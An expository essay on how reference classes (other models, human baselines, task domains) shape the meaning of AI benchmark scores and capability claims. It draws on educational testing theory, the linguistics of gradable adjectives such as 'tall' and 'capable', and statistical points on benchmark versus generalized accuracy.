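# Reference classes for reporting capability thresholds and benchmark scores in AI evaluation

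## What does a reference class add to a reported AI result?

A reference class is the set of systems, people or tasks that someone uses to interpret an AI test result. A school mark of fourteen out of twenty, for example, is good or bad depending on how hard the paper was and how the other pupils did. The choice of reference class matters because AI developers publish test results with most new models, and some companies and regulators now tie safety duties to those results.

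Most of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task or question is an item, and the score is usually the share of items that the system gets right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, adds to this definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as a shared framework for comparing models. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, "evaluation" means what others often call a benchmark. A baseline is the measured or assumed performance of some reference class on the same tasks, such as the average score of a group of novices.

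Most of the systems under test are general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct kinds of task. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), contrasts them with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. The obvious reference class for a chess program is chess players and other chess programs, but there is no obvious reference class for a model that both drafts contracts and debugs code.

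A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires some action, such as tighter security. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. Such a document typically commits the developer to certain measures once its systems reach predefined thresholds.

### One score and four claims

In an invented example, a model solves 72 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark. Novices solve 40 on average and specialists 81. The median current model solves 65 and the best solves 90. The developer could truthfully write "72%", "better than the median model" or "below specialist level", and might be tempted to write "highly capable", but each of these descriptions makes a different claim.

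Someone who reads only "72%" does not know whether the tasks were hard. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends baselines to help evaluators judge whether a score of 10%, for example, is strong or poor. The reader also does not know whether the figure describes performance on the benchmark's fixed questions or across the wider universe of similar questions. In *New Report*, a February 2026 notice, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error for the pool is the square root of 0.72 × 0.28 / 100, or about 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 81%. The score on the 100 tasks themselves has no such sampling error. The reader also needs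 to know which system was tested and how. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators identify the system by name and version and give the test conditions, including any tools and limits on how much text the model may produce.

"Better than the median model" would be equally true of a score of 66 or 89, so the reader can't tell what the model scored. The reader also needs to know which models the press office counted, and on what date. If several laboratories release stronger models next month, the claim can become false even though the model still solves the same 72 tasks. The lead may also be partly luck, since 65 lies inside the interval above and a new sample of 100 tasks could shrink or reverse the gap.

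The phrase "below specialist level" doesn't describe the specialists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls for reports to give the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It does so because outsiders can hardly interpret a comparison with "experts" without knowing what kind of expert took part. Some specialists could also have scored 60, below the model, even though the average was 81. And the word "level" suggests a general rank, but the specialists and the model were compared on only these 100 tasks.

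"Highly capable" doesn't specify any tasks, number or comparison. A score of 72 looks high next to novices' scores but not next to the best model's. "Capable", like "tall", is a matter of degree, so a reader needs a standard for how capable something must be to count as "capable". Linguists and philosophers have debated whether a reference class has to supply that standard for words of this kind.

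The wording matters when a threshold is involved. Suppose the developer had promised extra security for any model that solves 70 of these tasks. It would now have to add that security. With the same test results, it would not have to add any if it had set the threshold at "specialist level", measured by the average of 81.

A reference class can also sit inside a formula, where it is easier to miss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes its own model, combines results from several benchmarks by rescaling each one:

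z = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here s is the raw score, f a lower reference score and h an upper one, so a model at the lower reference gets 0 and a model at the upper reference gets 1. In the invented example, with novices as the lower reference and specialists as the upper, 72 becomes 32/41, or about 0.78. With the best model as the upper reference, it becomes 32/50, or 0.64. If a new best model then scores 95, the older model's normalized score drops to 0.58, even though its raw score is still 72. The Beam developers updated their upper reference with stronger models during development, and they say that aggregate scores are directly comparable only under the same reference set.

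### Tasks, systems and people

The example contains three kinds of reference class. The tasks define the ability being measured, while the other models and the human groups help readers judge how much of that ability counts as a lot. Reports often confuse these classes, and ambiguous terms make this easier to do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the phrase "human or AI baselines", so a model that "beats the baseline" may have beaten last year's model or a panel of chemists. Reports also confuse tasks with people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, describe the science questions in a benchmark called GPQA Diamond as PhD-level, and report that experts in the relevant fields average about 70% on them. The label describes the questions and the 70% is the experts' score, so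 neither shows that a high-scoring model is "PhD-level" at the other things people with doctorates do.

A reference class can directly determine a system's grade, as in *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how often a system gives unsafe responses. The benchmark grades each system against the worse score of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn a grade of Good or better. The designers expect this reference to improve over time and raise the safety expectation, so a system with an unchanged rate of unsafe responses could later receive a lower grade.

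Whether the system being evaluated belongs to the reference class also affects how stable the comparison is. If the class is AI models, every new release changes the population and can shift its median. If the class is chemists, a new release leaves their results unchanged, because a model doesn't become a chemist however many it outscores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends comparing models with human performance partly because it is a more static comparison point than the latest best models.

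Comparing an AI system's score with human scores loses some of the inferences that a human score normally supports. Burden (2024) notes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that universities use standardised tests because they expect the scores to predict later success. This works to the extent that, in people, doing well on the test correlates with other abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of AI systems as "jagged", because the systems succeed on some hard tasks but fail on simpler ones. The NIST researchers tested 22 language models on GPQA Diamond and found that a question's difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. They add that the writers' labels may be wrong even for humans, which makes the result weaker evidence of a difference between models and people. Romero and colleagues cite contrary evidence from simple tasks such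 as addition and anagrams, where human and AI errors do correlate, given a good measure of difficulty. Human scores are probably still a usable yardstick for a system outside the reference class, but an examiner would need separate evidence to draw the same conclusions from a model's 81 as from a chemist's.

### Glaser's distinction

Educational testers faced much the same problem in the mid-twentieth century. The psychologist Robert Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War, as James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for teachers. The armed forces wanted the best applicants for a limited number of places, so it made sense to compare each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees. Glaser later worked on programmed instruction, in which students moved through small steps and the designers kept revising the material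 until nearly everyone learned it. Nearly everyone then scored close to full marks, so teachers learned almost nothing from ranking the students.

In a 1963 article, Glaser distinguished two ways of reading a score. A norm-referenced result gives a position within a population, such as a percentile. A criterion-referenced result describes what the test-taker can do, regardless of what others can do. *Limited aspects of reality*, a study of language testing (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013), quotes Glaser as saying that criterion-referenced results depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced results on "a relative standard".

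Popham gives the example of a spelling test that samples from 250 hard words. On a criterion-referenced interpretation, a pupil who gets 90% right has mastered about 90% of the list. The same pupil could be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on who else took the test. Popham therefore argues that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations of tests, not the tests themselves. The invented score of 72 can be interpreted both ways. "Solves about 72% of tasks of this kind" is criterion-referenced, and "better than the median model" is norm-referenced.

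Glaser's classroom has a close parallel in AI testing. Evaluators call a benchmark "saturated" when it no longer usefully separates the high-scoring models. A model's rank then gives almost no useful information, but it may still be worth knowing that the model solves almost every task of this kind, if the tasks are worth doing.

The criterion in a criterion-referenced result is best understood as a domain, meaning a clearly described skill or body of knowledge, though many people take it to be a pass mark. Fulcher and Svalberg consider the pass mark a corruption of Glaser's idea, which they say concerned actual performance in real-world activities, and they trace pass marks for mastery to Robert Mager in 1962. Popham finds both senses in Glaser's own article but agrees that the domain is the useful one. A criterion-referenced AI result therefore needs a class of tasks, though not a class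 of other performers. A threshold of "70 out of 100" is criterion-referenced only if somebody has described the tasks that the 100 stand for.

### Is a claim without a class incomplete?

People disagree about whether a capability claim needs a reference class of other performers. The case for including one is that a score reflects the difficulty of the tasks as much as the ability of the model. A tester can raise a score from 72 to 90 by using easier tasks without changing the model, and comparison with known performers is the most convenient way to gauge difficulty. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of people who use benchmarks in research, product work and policy, gives this view some support. It found that all of them used scores to compare models and that few treated a score as an absolute signal. This is evidence about today's benchmarks and does not settle what a capability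 claim must contain. The same people also relied on other measures for later decisions, since a better model might still not be good enough.

The opposing view starts with what the system has to be good enough to do. Burden holds that to call a system fit for purpose is to predict that it will perform acceptably on future instances of its task, and complains that current benchmarks mostly permit only comparison with other models on an arbitrary set of items. If a hospital needs 95 of the 100 tasks done correctly, the score of 72 is enough to show that the model falls short, and the median model's score is irrelevant. A possible harm can also set the standard. A regulator worried about weapons wants to know whether the model's help would be enough to build one, regardless of which other models could also help.

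A measurement scale is another candidate. The glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines "populational" measurements as those that depend on the entire population of subjects, and gives length in metres as an example of a ratio scale, on which differences and ratios are both meaningful. A plank is two metres long whatever the other planks are like. Romero and colleagues want something similar for AI, partly because they consider a population of models too volatile to measure against. They rate each test item by how much of a given ability it demands, but they calibrate the levels by the share of the world's population that would succeed, so the units still depend on people.

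Fulcher and Svalberg discuss tests for would-be air traffic controllers, which aim to define minimum competence and avoid passing anyone who lacks it. To find that minimum, testers may study people already known to be successful, borderline or weak at the job. The result doesn't mention those people, and a candidate passes or fails regardless of how other candidates do. A reference class can therefore help set a standard without appearing in the claim, and the disagreement is largely over whether it should appear there anyway. An airline passenger has little use for it, but someone who suspects that the testers chose the wrong controllers as their model of competence can't check without it.

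## Do words such as "tall" and "capable" need a reference class?

A test for air traffic controllers can use a class of people to set its standard and then report a result that doesn't refer to them. Linguists disagree about whether ordinary words such as "tall" work in a similar way. Some think a reference class, which they call a comparison class, is involved whenever someone calls something tall. Others think a class is only one of the things that can set the standard, and that some words don't need one.

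"Tall", "expensive" and "capable" are gradable terms, meaning they apply to a greater or lesser degree. Most of the disagreement concerns their positive form, as in "Kim is tall", rather than comparisons such as "Kim is taller than Lee" or measurements such as "Kim is 1.80 m tall". A developer who calls a model "highly capable" is using the positive form with an intensifier.

### Starting from degrees

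On the degree analysis, a gradable adjective relates a thing to points on a scale. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, writes the meaning of "tall" as a set of pairs, each made up of an individual x and a degree d such that x's height is at least d. The word alone is not yet true or false of anybody, because the degree is missing. In "six feet tall" the measure phrase supplies it, and in "taller than Lee" Lee's height does. "Kim is tall" contains no such phrase, so degree theorists usually assume an unpronounced element that supplies a standard, s:

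"x is tall" is true if and only if height(x) ≥ s

The standard, s, is the degree that something must reach for the positive form of an adjective, such as "tall", to be true of it. Whether these adjectives need a reference class depends on what determines s.

In 1972, Renate Bartsch and Theo Vennemann proposed taking s from the norm of a class, such as its average. A man of 1.80 m is then tall relative to a group of men who average 1.75 m, but not relative to a basketball team that averages 2 m. The invented model that solved 72 of 100 benchmark tasks would be above the novices' norm of 40 and below the specialists' norm of 81. If this is how the positive form works, every plain use of "tall" or "capable" needs a class, because without a class there is no norm.

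### Starting from classes

In 1972, Samuel Wheeler instead derived degrees from classes, as did Klein (1980) in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*. In Klein's version, "tall" sorts the members of a class into those that are definitely tall, those that are definitely not, and any that the speakers can't decide about. The context supplies the class. If someone says Lana is clever, and everyone present knows that Lana is a chimp, they will take it to mean clever for a chimp.

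Klein and Wheeler both define "taller" in terms of "tall". For Klein, Kim is taller than Lee if, relative to some class of the things under discussion, Kim counts as tall and Lee does not. Wheeler's rule is simpler and uses only the class containing just Kim and Lee. Both rules require that if Kim counts as tall and Lee does not relative to one class, the reverse is not true relative to any other. Klein illustrates this with six blocks. He applies "tall" to all six, then to smaller and smaller groups, each time separating blocks that an earlier sorting had left together. The result is a complete ranking in which two blocks of exactly the same height share a place. A degree of height is then the set of all things that share a place.

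Klein had two main reasons for preferring this order. A wide variety of languages form the comparative from the positive, as English forms "taller" from "tall", so he thought the meaning of "taller" should also be built from the meaning of "tall". He also thought the degree analysis was circular in Max Cresswell's version, which defined Bill's degree of height as the set of everything exactly as tall as Bill. That definition relies on "taller than", the relation that degrees were supposed to explain. Kennedy defends degrees but concedes part of the point about word forms. If plain "tall" contains an extra element, one would expect some language to pronounce it, but linguists know of no language that must pronounce it.

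A small difference in height is a problem for the class-first view. Suppose Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm. "Kim is taller than Lee" is true, so on Klein's and Wheeler's rules there must be a class that makes Kim tall and Lee not tall. "Kim is tall compared to Lee" seems to call for exactly that class, yet it sounds wrong. Kennedy takes this as evidence for the degree analysis, where "taller" and plain "tall" both come from a neutral relation to degrees and plain "tall" can impose conditions of its own. But the example also counts against a standard set at the class average, because Kim is above the pair's average of 89.75 cm and would therefore count as tall.

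Klein's approach has fewer followers. Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness and linguistics*, also takes the positive form as basic, but warns that this is not a common view. The choice between the two approaches does not matter much for whether "highly capable" needs a class, because Klein requires a class for every positive form, and so do Bartsch and Vennemann.

### Evidence that people use a class

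A speaker can say without contradiction that an animal is small for an elephant but not small, because "small" doesn't stand for one fixed size. The speaker compares the animal first with elephants and then with animals in general, or perhaps with everything in the zoo.

"Everyone in my family is tall" can be true of a family that includes a 1.90 m man and a 1.12 m four-year-old. On the natural reading, the man is tall for a man and the child is tall for a four-year-old. No single height could be the standard for both, so the reference class must be able to change from one family member to the next within a single sentence.

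Klein has a similar example from a furniture shop. A customer points at an armchair and then at a sofa and says, "This is comfortable, and that is too." The customer can mean that one is comfortable for a chair and the other for a sofa. With "This is a comfortable one, and that is too", the customer can't switch classes, because "one" has to stand for the same kind of thing both times. Klein concludes that the class belongs to the background of the conversation and is not a hidden noun in the sentence. A single "capable" applied to two systems may therefore involve two classes, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording.

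Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues, in *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference*, used pictures of animals and plants to test how listeners infer a class that nobody has named. In one experiment, with 200 participants after exclusions, people saw either a group of mixed dogs or a group of Great Danes. They then read that a friend, far off beside another Great Dane, had said something like "That Great Dane is big" or "That's a big dog", and they completed the sentence "It is big relative to other ...". For the same remark, people gave answers such as "dogs" more often when the group was mixed than when it contained only Great Danes. The noun also affected their answers, with "dog" making them more likely to choose dogs in general and "Great Dane" making them more likely to choose the breed.

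The position of the noun also made a difference. In another experiment, participants rated descriptions of a Great Dane of ordinary size, which is big for a dog but not for its breed. They liked "That's a big Great Dane" much less than "That Great Dane is big". Tessler and colleagues explain that a noun at the start of the sentence may only identify the dog, whereas a noun after "big" is more likely to give the comparison class. If this carries over to AI, "this is a capable small model" should suggest a comparison with small models more strongly than "this small model is capable" does. However, the experiments used only "big" and "small", and only things whose usual sizes people already knew. Most readers know much less about what small models can usually do.

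### Why the class does not fix the standard

This evidence supports using a reference class, but not the claim that the class's average is the standard. *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007), an earlier article by Christopher Kennedy, gives several examples against that claim.

It makes sense to say that a gymnast is slightly above the average height for gymnasts but still isn't tall for a gymnast. This would be a contradiction if "tall for a gymnast" meant "taller than the average gymnast".

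Suppose everybody knows the median rent on a street, and one flat there costs $725, a little above it. The flat definitely costs more than the median, but there is no definite answer to whether it is expensive for that street. Two people who agree about every rent on the street could still disagree about that. The flat remains a borderline case even though they have named the class and measured all its members.

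The noun that follows an adjective is not always its reference class. A speaker who is thinking of cars in general may call one of BMW's cheaper models an "expensive BMW". Tessler and colleagues found that when a picture showed a mixed group of dogs, participants usually took "a big Great Dane" to mean big for a dog rather than big for a Great Dane. A phrase such as "a highly capable open model" is therefore weak evidence that the writer had open models in mind as the class.

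The trouble with the rent is an everyday version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. A rent of $3,000 is clearly expensive for this street. It is hard to deny that if one rent is expensive for this street, a rent one dollar lower is too. But applying that premise 2,500 times leads to the absurd conclusion that $500 is expensive for this street. Including "for this street" in every step doesn't prevent this conclusion.

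The same argument applies to a benchmark. Suppose a model that solves 9,000 of 10,000 tasks is highly capable for a current model. Solving one task fewer could hardly change that, but repeating this step 8,000 times leads to the conclusion that a model that solves 1,000 tasks is also highly capable. The premise that one task makes no difference is less plausible for a benchmark with fewer tasks, because each step is larger, but there would still be borderline cases. Van Rooij recounts Haim Gaifman's example of "large number of fingers", where a single finger can matter but five and six are still borderline.

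Kennedy uses the paradox to test theories of what "tall" means. One premise of the paradox is that if one person is tall, so is anybody a tiny bit shorter. If "tall" meant "at least as tall as the average for the class", this premise would mean that if one person reaches the average, so does anybody a tiny bit shorter. People reject that at once, because someone a millimetre below the average doesn't reach it. They don't reject the original premise so easily, so "tall" can't mean "at least as tall as the average for the class".

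Van Rooij distinguishes context dependence from vagueness. "Left" depends on where one is standing but is hardly vague, while "bush" is vague but hardly depends on context. "Tall" has both properties. Adding "for a gymnast" removes much of the context dependence, because readers no longer have to guess whether the speaker meant gymnasts or women in general, but "tall" remains vague. Similarly, naming the reference class in an evaluation report reduces context dependence, but a cut-off still requires a number.

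A class can also give listeners a rough idea of the standard without fixing it. Kennedy describes a model by Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman in which the listener treats the standard as unknown and reasons about probabilities. Suppose someone points to a nail and says that it is long. If 75% of household nails counted as long, the listener would learn very little from the remark, so a standard that low is unlikely. A standard that only 1% of nails could meet is also unlikely, because it would make the remark too strong. The listener ends up expecting a nail well above average in length, but still considers a range of standards possible. A reader told that a system is "highly capable for a current model" is probably in much the same position, if they have any idea how capability varies across current models.

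### What people's interests add

Whether a word such as "tall" applies depends on more than the reference class. *Shifting Sands* (Graff, 2000) argues that it depends partly on the interests of the people involved. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, analyses "That car is expensive" as "That car costs significantly more than is typical", and "old for a mouse" as "has significantly more age than is typical for a mouse". Besides the class, this analysis includes a norm ("typical") and a judgement about which differences are significant.

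The same reference class can have more than one norm. In Graff's example, someone calls both Fido, who is fourteen, and Rover, who is twenty, old for a dog. Rover has lived much longer than dogs normally do, while Fido has only passed the age at which dogs are healthiest. Norms can also come from expectations. An aunt who hasn't seen her nephew for months may exclaim that he is so tall because he has grown more than she expected, even though she knows he is short for his age. A laboratory that calls its new model "remarkably capable for its size" could mean either that the model outperforms others of that size or that it outperforms the laboratory's forecast.

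Whether a difference is significant depends on what people are trying to do. Graff describes a child who watches an adult make coffee and points out that a few grains have fallen from the scoop. The amount in the scoop has changed, but for making coffee the two amounts might as well be the same. Graff extends this to height. When somebody is actively comparing two people of almost equal height, the two count as the same height for present purposes, so one can't be significantly taller than the norm unless the other is too.

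This lets Graff explain why the sorites premise is so tempting. Each step is true while someone is considering it, because considering it makes the two cases count as the same. The general premise is still false, and there is a boundary somewhere in the series, but nobody can find it by inspecting one pair after another. Graff thinks other accounts leave out this explanation. On Kit Fine's theory, for instance, the general premise is false, but the theory doesn't properly explain why people were inclined to accept it.

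Whether one grain of coffee seems to matter can depend on what the coffee is for. If Smith wants enough to make a drink, one grain fewer seems never to matter. If he wants enough to tip a finely calibrated balance with twenty quarters on the other pan, one grain might well matter, and nobody would accept the premise that it never does. The demands of a task can thus set a precise standard where a reference class sets a vague one, and "capable enough to" works the same way.

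One drawback of Graff's account is that a building could stop being tall because people's interests changed, even if every building stayed the same height. Graff also sets aside the question of whose interests count. That question is hard to set aside with AI systems, because a difference of three tasks in a hundred may be negligible to a developer choosing a model for a chatbot but significant to a hospital. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises both Graff's solution and the rival idea that a vague word changes its content as one moves down the series. Kennedy points out that any explanation specific to the positive form of adjectives is incomplete, since nouns such as "heap" also produce the paradox.

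MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, instead explains vagueness as indecision about where to draw the line. On this view, someone who hesitates over the $725 flat hasn't decided how to use the word, rather than lacking a fact about rents. These theories disagree about why the line is hard to find, but none implies that people could find it by describing the class in more detail.

### Comparisons and measurements

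Comparisons avoid most of these difficulties. On the degree analysis, the standard in "Kim is taller than Lee" is Lee's height, so the sentence needs neither a norm nor a class. It is true or false in the same way whether the two are toddlers or basketball players. Klein's rule for comparatives does use classes, but it requires only that some suitable class exist, so a listener doesn't have to know which one the speaker has in mind.

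A measurement such as "1.80 m tall" also needs no reference class. Van Rooij warns against treating measurements as perfectly precise, because no one can establish that a physical object is exactly 1.80 m long. Scientists therefore allow a margin of error, and a small sorites argument can arise within that margin. This problem is much smaller than the one with "tall", because the margin for a length can be a few millimetres, while people's cutoffs for "tall" may differ by several centimetres.

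Words that depend on several abilities are harder to use even in comparisons. Klein imagines that there are only two ways of being clever, handling numbers and handling people, and that Sue is better with numbers and Dick with people. Klein argues that "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is neither true nor false if both abilities matter and there is no agreed way to weigh them. It becomes definitely true if the speakers agree to consider only numbers.

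Comparisons of this kind may not even produce a ranking. Timothy Grinsell, whose work Kennedy describes, applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's results on voting to words such as "healthy" and "talented". Arrow showed that when a group combines several individual rankings under certain reasonable conditions, the combined choices can run in a circle. The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose that testers rank three invented models, A, B and C, in three subjects:

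| Subject | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Coding | B | C | A |
| Writing | C | A | B |

If "more capable" means better in most subjects, A is more capable than B, B than C, and C than A. Averaging the scores would prevent this cycle, but someone would have to decide how much each subject counts. So "more capable than" does not need a class of performers, but it does need a class of tasks and sometimes a set of weights.

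### "Straight", "clean" and "safe"

"Tall" is a relative adjective, whose standard shifts with the context. Kennedy contrasts it with absolute adjectives, whose standard seems to be an end of the scale, such as "straight" (having no bend) and "bent" (having some bend). If one rod is straighter than another, the second isn't straight, and if one rod is more bent than another, the first is bent. But if Kim is taller than Lee, both might be tall, or neither. Absolute adjectives also combine with words that pick out an end of the scale, as in "completely straight" and "slightly bent". "Completely tall" is odd because there is no greatest possible height.

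Kristen Syrett and colleagues found a related difference when they showed people two glasses that were neither tall nor full. People chose the taller glass when asked for "the tall one", but objected to the request when asked for "the full one". They seem to adjust the standard for "tall" to suit two glasses, but not the standard for "full".

This would mean that some words need no class. Sassoon and Toledo doubt this in *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes*, because the standards for such words also vary. A knife clean enough for the kitchen may not be clean enough for surgery. A wine glass usually counts as full at about half its capacity, whereas a petrol tank has to be filled nearly to the top. People can even say, without contradicting themselves, that a tank is full but can still be topped up.

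Sassoon and Toledo therefore argue that every gradable adjective takes a class, but that the kind of member differs. For "tall", the members are other things of the same category. For "dirty", they are other possible states of the same object, so a person who calls a shirt dirty compares it with how that shirt would look if cleaner or dirtier. This fits Manfred Bierwisch's observation that some people can be tall only if others are short, but some can be industrious without anyone being lazy. It would also explain why "This glass is full for a wine glass" sounds strange. "For a wine glass" introduces a comparison with other glasses, but we judge whether a glass is full by comparing it with other possible states of the same glass.

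The proposal keeps the rule that every such word takes a class, but it uses "class" very broadly. Nobody can sample the possible states of a shirt as they might sample the heights of gymnasts. So even if Sassoon and Toledo are right, a person who calls something clean or full need not name any other object, though they may still need to say what kind of object it is.

"Safe" and "dangerous" behave like "clean" and "dirty" on some of these tests. "Completely safe" and "slightly dangerous" are ordinary English, while "completely dangerous" and "slightly safe" are odd. That suggests that "safe" means free of danger and "dangerous" means having some. The other tests are less clear. Many people would agree that driving is more dangerous than flying but not that driving is dangerous. If any danger at all were enough to make an activity dangerous, the first claim would imply the second. "Both cars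 are safe, but the red one is safer" also sounds fine. Linguists have used a similar sentence about two clean towels, which Sassoon and Toledo discuss, as evidence that the standard for "clean" can lie below the top of the scale. "Safe for a motorcycle" also sounds more natural than "full for a wine glass".

People probably use "safe" in both ways. A safe motorcycle may be one with no danger worth worrying about, or one that is less dangerous than most motorcycles. *AILuminate*'s grades follow the second sense, since they depend on the results of other AI systems. A buyer can't conclude from a good grade alone that a system is safe in the first sense. The word "for" can also mislead, because "safe for children" names the people at risk, not a class of similar products.

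### Applying the theories to "capable"

Linguists developed these theories with examples about people, prices and dogs. Conclusions about "capable" as a description of AI come from applying the theories, not from studying AI systems or how people read reports on them.

"Capable of translating Greek" means that the system can do the task, so it needs a description of the task but no class of performers. Plain "capable" looks more like "tall", because one model can be more capable than another without either being capable. It also resembles Klein's "clever", because a system can have ability at one task but not another. A reader of "this model is capable" therefore has to work out which tasks the writer means and what standard applies, and a reference class may help with the standard. "Good" may differ, because in a phrase such as "good knife" the noun seems to supply the standard.

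Humans are a natural reference class for an AI model, but "capable for a human" is an odd description of one, because "for a" presupposes that the thing described belongs to the class. "Tall for a jockey" is similarly out of place as a description of somebody who isn't a jockey, however tall they are.

Klein's theory provides a reason, which he illustrates with people watching jockeys weigh in before a race. Bill is a jockey and counts as tall. Sam is a basketball player whom nobody has mentioned. If "Sam is tall" were true relative to the jockeys, Sam would be part of the comparison, and Bill would no longer count as tall next to him. But it would be odd for "Sam is tall" to be false, since Sam is much taller than Bill. Klein concludes that it is neither true nor false, because "tall" has no application outside the class. He adds that if somebody said "Sam is tall", the others would probably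 widen the class to include him. The words "for a jockey" prevent them from widening it.

"Capable for a human" misfires for an AI model in the same way. The model might solve every task that any human can solve, and the phrase would still be wrong, because it presupposes that the model is a human. "As capable as a capable human" has no such problem. It is a comparison, so humans supply the standard and the model only has to reach it:

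ability(model) ≥ s(humans)

Comparing a model with humans requires a shared scale, but the model and the humans don't need to belong to the same class. The comparison is still vague if the writer doesn't specify which humans or how capable they are. "Solves as many of these tasks as the average specialist" removes most of that vagueness without requiring the model to be a specialist.

| Wording | What supplies the standard | Must the model belong to the class? |
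|---|---|---|
| "capable for a language model" | language models, together with a norm and someone's interests | yes |
| "capable for a human" | humans, together with a norm and someone's interests | yes, so the phrase misfires |
| "as capable as a capable human" | a human who counts as capable | no |
| "solves more of the 100 tasks than the average specialist" | the specialists' average | no |
| "solves 72 of the 100 tasks" | no standard | there is no class of performers |

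"Capable compared with specialists" would also avoid the membership problem, but a reader might take it as faint praise, because "Kim is tall compared to Lee" tends to suggest that Kim is not tall in general. The phrase also sounds wrong when the difference is tiny. If a model solved 82 tasks and the specialists averaged 81, "scored higher than the average specialist" would be true, but "capable compared with specialists" would suggest a larger gap.

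A writer could also choose a class broad enough to include the model, such as "anything that answers chemistry questions". But that class also includes students, professors and simple search programs, so it gives the reader little idea of what is typical.

When the reference class consists of AI models, it is clear what belongs to it, but new releases can make a claim such as "better than the median model" false. Klein describes someone who sorts two blocks into tall and short, then sorts them again after several taller blocks are added, so that the block first counted as tall now counts as short. Klein insists that the first judgement was not a mistake, because it was true relative to the class at the time. Under the consistency rule, the original two blocks stay in the same order. Similarly, "solves more of these tasks than its predecessor" stays true of a model however many stronger ones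 appear, although "capable for a current model" may not.

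## Which tasks does a benchmark score speak for?

The statement that a model "solves 72 of the 100 tasks" does not compare it with any class of performers, so it stays true however well other models do. But hardly anyone cares about those 100 tasks for their own sake. A law firm wants to know how the model will do on its own contracts, which are not in the benchmark. The score measures performance on the benchmark's tasks, and treating it as a claim about ability assumes that those tasks represent a wider class.

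### Fixed items and the population behind them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the statistics behind NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed items, generalized accuracy is accuracy on the population those items represent, and the two need different calculations.

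If a model always solves the same 80 of 100 items and always fails the other 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4 percentage points, even though a second run would give 80 again. NIST finds that this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy (on all questions of that kind) but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (on these 100 items). Real models sometimes change their answers between runs, so benchmark accuracy has some uncertainty too, which evaluators can reduce by running each item several times. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in which case one clearly did better on the benchmark but it is unclear whether it is better at similar questions.

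Two groups of questions can also have the same average score but different patterns of variation. A set of models that NIST tested scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic results, the table results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. New questions would therefore probably change the table score more, while rerunning the same questions would change the logic score more.

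The 4-point standard error covers only the luck of drawing items from one population. It doesn't cover a change of population. Suppose that the 100 items are 60 easy ones, of which the model solves 95%, and 40 hard ones, of which it solves 57.5%. Someone whose own work is 30% easy and 70% hard should expect a different result:

0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 57.5 = 80

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 57.5 = 68.75

The 95% interval around 80 runs from about 72 to 88, so 68.75 lies outside it. Adding more items in the original mix wouldn't help. With 10,000 items, the standard error would fall to 0.4 points, but the interval would narrow around 80, which is the wrong number for this user.

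If the evaluators publish the two subscores, readers can reweight them to match their own work. The new estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 5.5 points, because 40 items now carry 70% of the weight. It is still better for those readers than a more precise estimate based on a different mix of tasks.

### One model on two benchmarks

Reweighting works only if the benchmark includes items of every kind that matters, and often it doesn't. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). But the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

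Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems to be difficult and to have definite answers that a program can check. The Remote Labor Index collects projects that freelancers have done for pay, in fields such as animation and architecture, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Neither set is a random sample of a larger population, because nobody has a list of all mathematical problems or all freelance jobs to draw from.

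The two percentages don't conflict, because the benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their grading. FrontierMath gives full credit for a correct number however the model reached it, whereas a Remote Labor Index project fails if it falls a little short of the freelancer's version. The 76-point gap between the scores therefore doesn't measure anything in particular, and their average, about 59%, doesn't describe performance on any task that people actually have.

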